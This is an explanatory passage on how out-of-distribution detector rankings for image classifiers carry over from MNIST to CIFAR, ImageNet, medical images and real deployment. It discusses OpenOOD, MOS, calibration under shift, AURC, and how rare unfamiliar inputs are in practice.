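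A result below chance is therefore a reason to inspect the test, not proof of a leak, because density models trained on garments score far below 0.5 on digits even when the test is set up correctly. A clean result also doesn't show that a pair of data sets tests recognition of content. In Balachandran's audit, the linear classifier scored 1.000 on all 18 far combinations, but also on STL-10 against CIFAR-10, which share nine of their ten classes.

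## Do results on small images carry over to larger ones and to deployment?

General findings from small images often carry over to larger ones, but the ranking of detectors usually doesn't. The Mahalanobis score, for example, is the best detector on MNIST's near sets and one of the worst on ImageNet's. ImageNet results are also an unreliable guide to medical images, where several of the methods that do well on ImageNet score close to guessing and the ranking is more like the one on MNIST. In real use, unfamiliar inputs may also be so rare that nearly every alarm is false, even with a detector that did well in tests.

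### From MNIST to ImageNet

The usual ImageNet set has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The first version of OpenOOD included it, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested it more thoroughly in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They kept the classes used for tuning separate from those used for testing. They also trained each network three times instead of once, except on the full ImageNet.

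They also dropped MNIST as a familiar set, keeping it only as a far unfamiliar set for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They give no specific reason, but they criticise the first version for relying on small data sets and write that larger ones "obviously carry greater importance". Yang and colleagues had already noted that scores on some benchmarks were above 99%, which left no room for useful improvement. The new version also dropped tests with held-out classes, because splitting a small data set leaves few classes.

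The table shows AUROCs on near sets. ReAct and ASH are newer methods that change a network's features before it calculates the logits. ReAct caps unusually large values, while ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Method | MNIST (2022) | CIFAR-10 (2023) | ImageNet (2022) | ImageNet (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.693 | 0.760 |
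| Largest logit | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.736 | 0.765 |
| Energy | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.735 | 0.759 |
| ODIN | 0.924 | 0.829 | 0.732 | 0.748 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.554 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.808 | 0.711 |
| ReAct | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.793 | 0.774 |
| ASH | – | 0.753 | – | 0.782 |

In the 2023 results, nearest neighbours scored 15 points higher than ASH on CIFAR-10 but 7 points lower on ImageNet. Softmax, the largest logit and energy score similarly in every column, so the choice among them matters little at any scale. Differences between methods are also fairly small on ImageNet's near sets, apart from the Mahalanobis score. They are larger on its far sets, where ASH scores 0.957 and softmax 0.852.

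The two ImageNet columns use the same familiar set but rank the methods differently. Nearest neighbours scored more than 11 points above softmax in 2022 and 5 points below it in 2023. The most obvious change is in the unfamiliar images. The 2022 near sets included ImageNet-O, whose makers picked photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 with the softmax score, which puts softmax at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues replaced these near sets with two others. A change of rank between MNIST and ImageNet therefore can't be attributed to image size alone.

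How well a method works also depends on the network. ASH and ReAct were the best two methods on a ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers. A variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts a general background distance did better on vision transformers than on the ResNet-50.

Methods that need special training lost most of their advantage on ImageNet. Teaching a network to predict how far an image has been rotated gave an AUROC of 0.927 on CIFAR-10's near sets, compared with 0.880 for softmax. On ImageNet it gave 0.765, compared with 0.760 for softmax. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training at that scale.

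In a harder test, blurred, stylised and newly collected photographs of known classes also counted as familiar. On ImageNet, most detectors' near-set AUROC fell by more than 10 points, and softmax's fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The detectors evidently flagged many images of known classes just because they looked different.

### What more classes do

MNIST has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, tested the effect of the number of classes by training a 101-layer network on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, with 700 images per class. With 50 classes, a softmax-based detector accepted 17.3% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. With 1,000 classes, it accepted 76.9%.

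With more classes, an unfamiliar image is more likely to resemble one of them. Ordinary errors also become more common, and confidence on familiar images drops, so the threshold has to be lowered. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and the total number of training images also grew with the number of classes.

Difficulty depends on more than the number of classes. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, but in Zhang and colleagues' results, softmax had a higher AUROC on the far sets for ImageNet (0.852) than on those for CIFAR-100 (0.778). The two classifiers were about equally accurate, at 76% for ImageNet and 77% for CIFAR-100.

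Huang and Li also compared older detectors on ImageNet, using plants, two sets of scenes and textures as unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.793 for softmax and 0.827 for energy. On plants it did worse than guessing, at 0.463. But on textures it accepted only 52% of unfamiliar images, compared with 83% for softmax, so it may still be useful when the expected change is mainly in texture.

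Their own method, MOS, divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts.

1. Add a class called "others" to each group, and calculate a separate softmax within each group.
2. During training, label an image with its class in its own group and with "others" in the remaining seven.
3. For a new image, find the group in which "others" has the lowest probability.
4. Flag the image if even that probability is high, because the image then seems to belong to no group.

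With MOS, a photograph of a truck only has to look unlike an animal and unlike a plant to count as unfamiliar, rather than unlike each of several hundred species. MOS raised the average AUROC to 0.901. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it with a different network and partly different unfamiliar sets, it scored 0.729 on the near sets and 0.828 on the far sets, below softmax on both. A detector designed on ImageNet can evidently lose its advantage when the network and unfamiliar images change, even if ImageNet is still the familiar set.

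### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly draw their familiar images from the same larger sets. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as familiar sets, and MNIST only as an unfamiliar one. It reports that several established methods are strongly biased towards particular data sets.

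The newer results also differ from older ones with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. In *Catalyst* (2026), ODIN had an AUROC of 0.952, against 0.913 for softmax. On Zhang and colleagues' far sets, ODIN scored 0.880 and softmax 0.907. Both studies used an 18-layer ResNet, but their unfamiliar sets only partly overlap, and the training and tuning may differ too. If the ranking of ODIN and softmax can change between two studies of CIFAR-10, a single study of MNIST is weak evidence about which does better on ImageNet.

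Even CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which come from the same collection, can give different impressions of how much two methods differ. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a new method that combines several existing scores. ViM, which adds to the energy score a measure of how much of an image's features lie outside the main directions of the training features, came second to it on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the new method accepted 15.6% of unfamiliar images and ViM accepted 16.5%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.0% and 38.4%. The CIFAR-10 results alone would have made the choice between the two methods look unimportant.

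An average over many unfamiliar sets can hide a weakness. *RankOOD* (2025) ranks G-ODIN, a method that changes how the network calculates its confidence, ahead of all others in one comparison on CIFAR-100. But on near sets, the unfamiliar sets most similar to the familiar one, G-ODIN was the worst method for every familiar set.

### Growing shift in digits, photographs, text and advertising

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few studies that treat MNIST as one case among several. It tests whether a classifier's probabilities stay trustworthy as its inputs move further from the training data.

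| Familiar data | Gradual shift | Entirely unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotated or moved digits | notMNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 corruptions at 5 levels | SVHN |
| ImageNet | 16 corruptions at 5 levels | – |
| Messages from 10 online newsgroups | Messages from 10 other newsgroups | A general collection of sentences |
| 37 million records of online adverts | Categories replaced at random | – |

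The main methods included plain softmax, dropout, ensembles of ten networks and temperature scaling, which adjusts a temperature T on held-out familiar data. They also included stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a range of values for each weight and averages predictions over many random draws of the weights.

One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better. If a classifier with two classes gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9, its score is (0.9² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.81. If it gives the wrong class a probability of only 0.6, its score is 0.36. The measure therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones.

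On MNIST, SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was less confident and made fewer confident mistakes. A researcher who had tested only on digits would have recommended it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles were best. SVI was hard to get to work on ImageNet and on the text network, and it did so badly on the advertising data that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of the plots. They conclude that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect their ranking on the other data sets, which was mostly consistent from one data set to another.

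Other findings on digits did carry over to the other datasets. For every method, both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images but did worse than ensembles and dropout under strong shift, and on the advertising data its Brier score was worse than that of plain softmax. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

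### Catching wrong answers in hospitals and forests

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared how well scores from several research fields detect wrong answers, the task most users care about. They tested the scores on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and new classes.

Some of the images came from WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts that occur in practice. In one set, Camelyon17, the classifier classifies images of small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they show a tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. In another, iWildCam, the classifier identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the shifted images come from cameras in new places.

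Their main measure, AURC, is the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is calculated by accepting predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaging the error rates of the accepted predictions after each step. If four predictions, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.146. If the wrong prediction had been the least confident, the average would have been 0.063. A method can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by ranking them below more of its correct predictions, so making extra errors that are easy to detect doesn't improve its score.

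The table shows AURC for ordinary convolutional networks. ConfidNet adds a second network that predicts how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. Deep Gamblers adds an output that lets the network decline to answer.

| Score | Tissue, same hospitals | Tissue, new hospital | Animals, same cameras | Animals, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
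| Largest logit | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 0.007 | 0.151 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| ConfidNet | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.004 | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.089 |

Deep Gamblers was the best of these methods on tissue from the same hospitals and the worst on tissue from a new one. ConfidNet did best at the new hospital, but its AURC on animal images was about twice that of softmax. Softmax was seldom the best in any column, but it never did badly compared with the others. Across the whole study, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method consistently beat plain or dropout-averaged softmax. The largest logit and the Mahalanobis score did better on entirely new classes that looked very different from the training images. Most earlier tests of such methods had used images of this kind.

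When the test images came from a new hospital, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) for softmax confidence rose fourteenfold, far more than the gap between most methods. For this task, making the classifier more robust would probably prevent more unnoticed errors than choosing a better confidence score.

They also found a rounding problem that should affect very accurate digit classifiers. When a network is extremely confident, a computer may round its largest softmax probability to exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked by confidence. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened for 82% of images when using 32-bit numbers. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones from 0.859 to 0.949. Some published methods may therefore have outperformed softmax partly because of rounding errors in the softmax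 scores.

### Medical images reverse the ImageNet ranking

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical data sets, divided into three tasks. One task was to recognise dividing cells in patches of 50 by 50 pixels, and its near sets contained other types of cancer, some from dogs. Another was to name the instrument in frames from gallbladder operations, and its near sets showed other instruments and operations. The third was to tell brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people, and its near sets contained scans showing strokes or tumours and scans from a different kind of machine.

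The table compares near-set AUROCs on these tasks with Zhang and colleagues' results for ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.497 | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.554 | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
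| ASH | 0.782 | 0.560 | 0.402 | 0.765 | 0.576 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

The method with the best medical average was no better than guessing on ImageNet. ASH, the best of these methods on ImageNet, was little better than guessing on cells and worse than guessing on instruments. Softmax failed partly because the classifiers were more confident on some unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When the instrument classifier labeled frames "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs.

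The winning method is less impressive than its average, partly because it needs examples of unfamiliar images to decide how much weight to give each layer. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that it mostly detects changes in appearance. It separated unfamiliar cells from familiar ones almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory all differed, but did much worse on a different type of cell from the same scanner and laboratory. A hospital could use it to detect a changed scanner setting, but should not rely on it to detect an unknown disease.

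Eleven methods have near-set results for MNIST and ImageNet from 2022, and also in OpenOOD v1.5 and the medical tests, so their rankings can be compared directly. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | −0.65 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet | | | −0.47 |

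The ranking of methods on MNIST matches the medical ranking much more closely than the ImageNet ranking does. These numbers are rough because they come from only eleven methods, and three of those, which all measure how unusual an image's features are, account for much of the pattern. The results also depend on which unfamiliar images are used. With the 2022 near sets for ImageNet, the correlation between MNIST and ImageNet is −0.14 instead of −0.65.

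Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that larger images are always closer to real use. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based methods work well on medical images because the pixel values vary less than in ImageNet and there are few classes, so the features form tighter groups. MNIST also has few classes, but its pixel values vary a lot because most are close to black or white. If their explanation is right, MNIST and the medical tasks may be alike in having few classes. NIST's 1992 advice to test a system on one's own kind of data also applies to detectors.

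### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Most of these tests contain thousands of unfamiliar images, often as many as familiar ones. In real use they may be much rarer. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are foreign, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.
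- The detector raises 5,090 alarms, of which 95, or 1.9%, are right.

In general, if a share b of inputs is foreign, the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share a of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

b · d / [b · d + (1 − b) · a]

This detector would do very well in a standard test, with an FPR95 of 0.05. But somebody would have to check more than 50 alarms for each foreign input found, and would probably soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 95 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, or 0.095%, while still catching 95% of the foreign ones. A user can learn almost nothing from AUROC and FPR95 about how a detector performs at such a strict threshold.

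The detectors in the medical tests were much weaker than the one in the example. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax detected only about 8% of near unfamiliar images on average, and ViM detected about 51%. If 1 input in 1,000 were foreign, about 0.2% of softmax's alarms and 1% of ViM's would be correct.

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when they arrive together. When a hospital replaces a scanner, for example, every image may change at once. A detector that flags 5% of familiar images and 95% of the new scanner's images would go from about 5 alarms per 100 images to about 95. Counting alarms over a day can therefore reveal a changed scanner, but it does not help find one odd image among thousands of ordinary ones.

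### Pretrained networks and the meaning of "unfamiliar"

A network trained only on MNIST has no shoes in its training data. Many current systems instead start from a network already trained on millions of images, often collected from the web, which probably include digits, clothes and animals. For such a network, an "unfamiliar" image usually falls outside the task's classes but resembles something in the training data.

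Zhang and colleagues needed outside training images for networks that would be tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They started with 800 ImageNet classes and had to remove 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet has therefore probably been trained on labeled examples of many things that a CIFAR test counts as unknown.

Pretraining seems to help. Jaeger and colleagues compared small convolutional networks with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. Softmax on the convolutional network had an AURC of 0.226, where lower is better. On the transformer, dropout-averaged softmax had 0.196 and the Mahalanobis score had 0.185. With about as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones, even a perfect ranking would score about 0.16, because the calculation continues until every image is accepted.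 The transformer with the Mahalanobis score therefore closed roughly half of the gap between softmax on the convolutional network and a perfect ranking. With the two sets exchanged, AURC fell from 0.312 for softmax on the convolutional network to 0.238 for softmax and 0.219 for the Mahalanobis score on the transformer. The transformer was also larger and had a different design, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

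Pretraining helped less reliably on field data. On tissue from a new hospital, the transformer cut softmax's AURC from 0.143 to 0.063. When Jaeger and colleagues averaged its predictions over dropout runs, the result improved slightly on familiar hospitals, but AURC at the new hospital rose to 0.304. On animal images from the same cameras, the transformer's AURC was 0.086, worse than the convolutional network's 0.062.

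Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on ImageNet that had much broader pretraining. The first, DINOv2, learns from images without labels, and they added a simple linear classifier to it. In all their detection tests, it beat a network of similar size trained only on ImageNet. They used the second, CLIP, without further training, by matching each image to the class names. CLIP was much better than the ImageNet-only network on far sets, but its results on near sets were mixed.

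Broad pretraining has not made detector rankings carry over. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested detectors built on CLIP in 17 domains. The detector with the best average result did not have the best worst-case result. Every detector failed badly in at least one domain, and even the one with the best worst case accepted 89% of unfamiliar images in its hardest domain.
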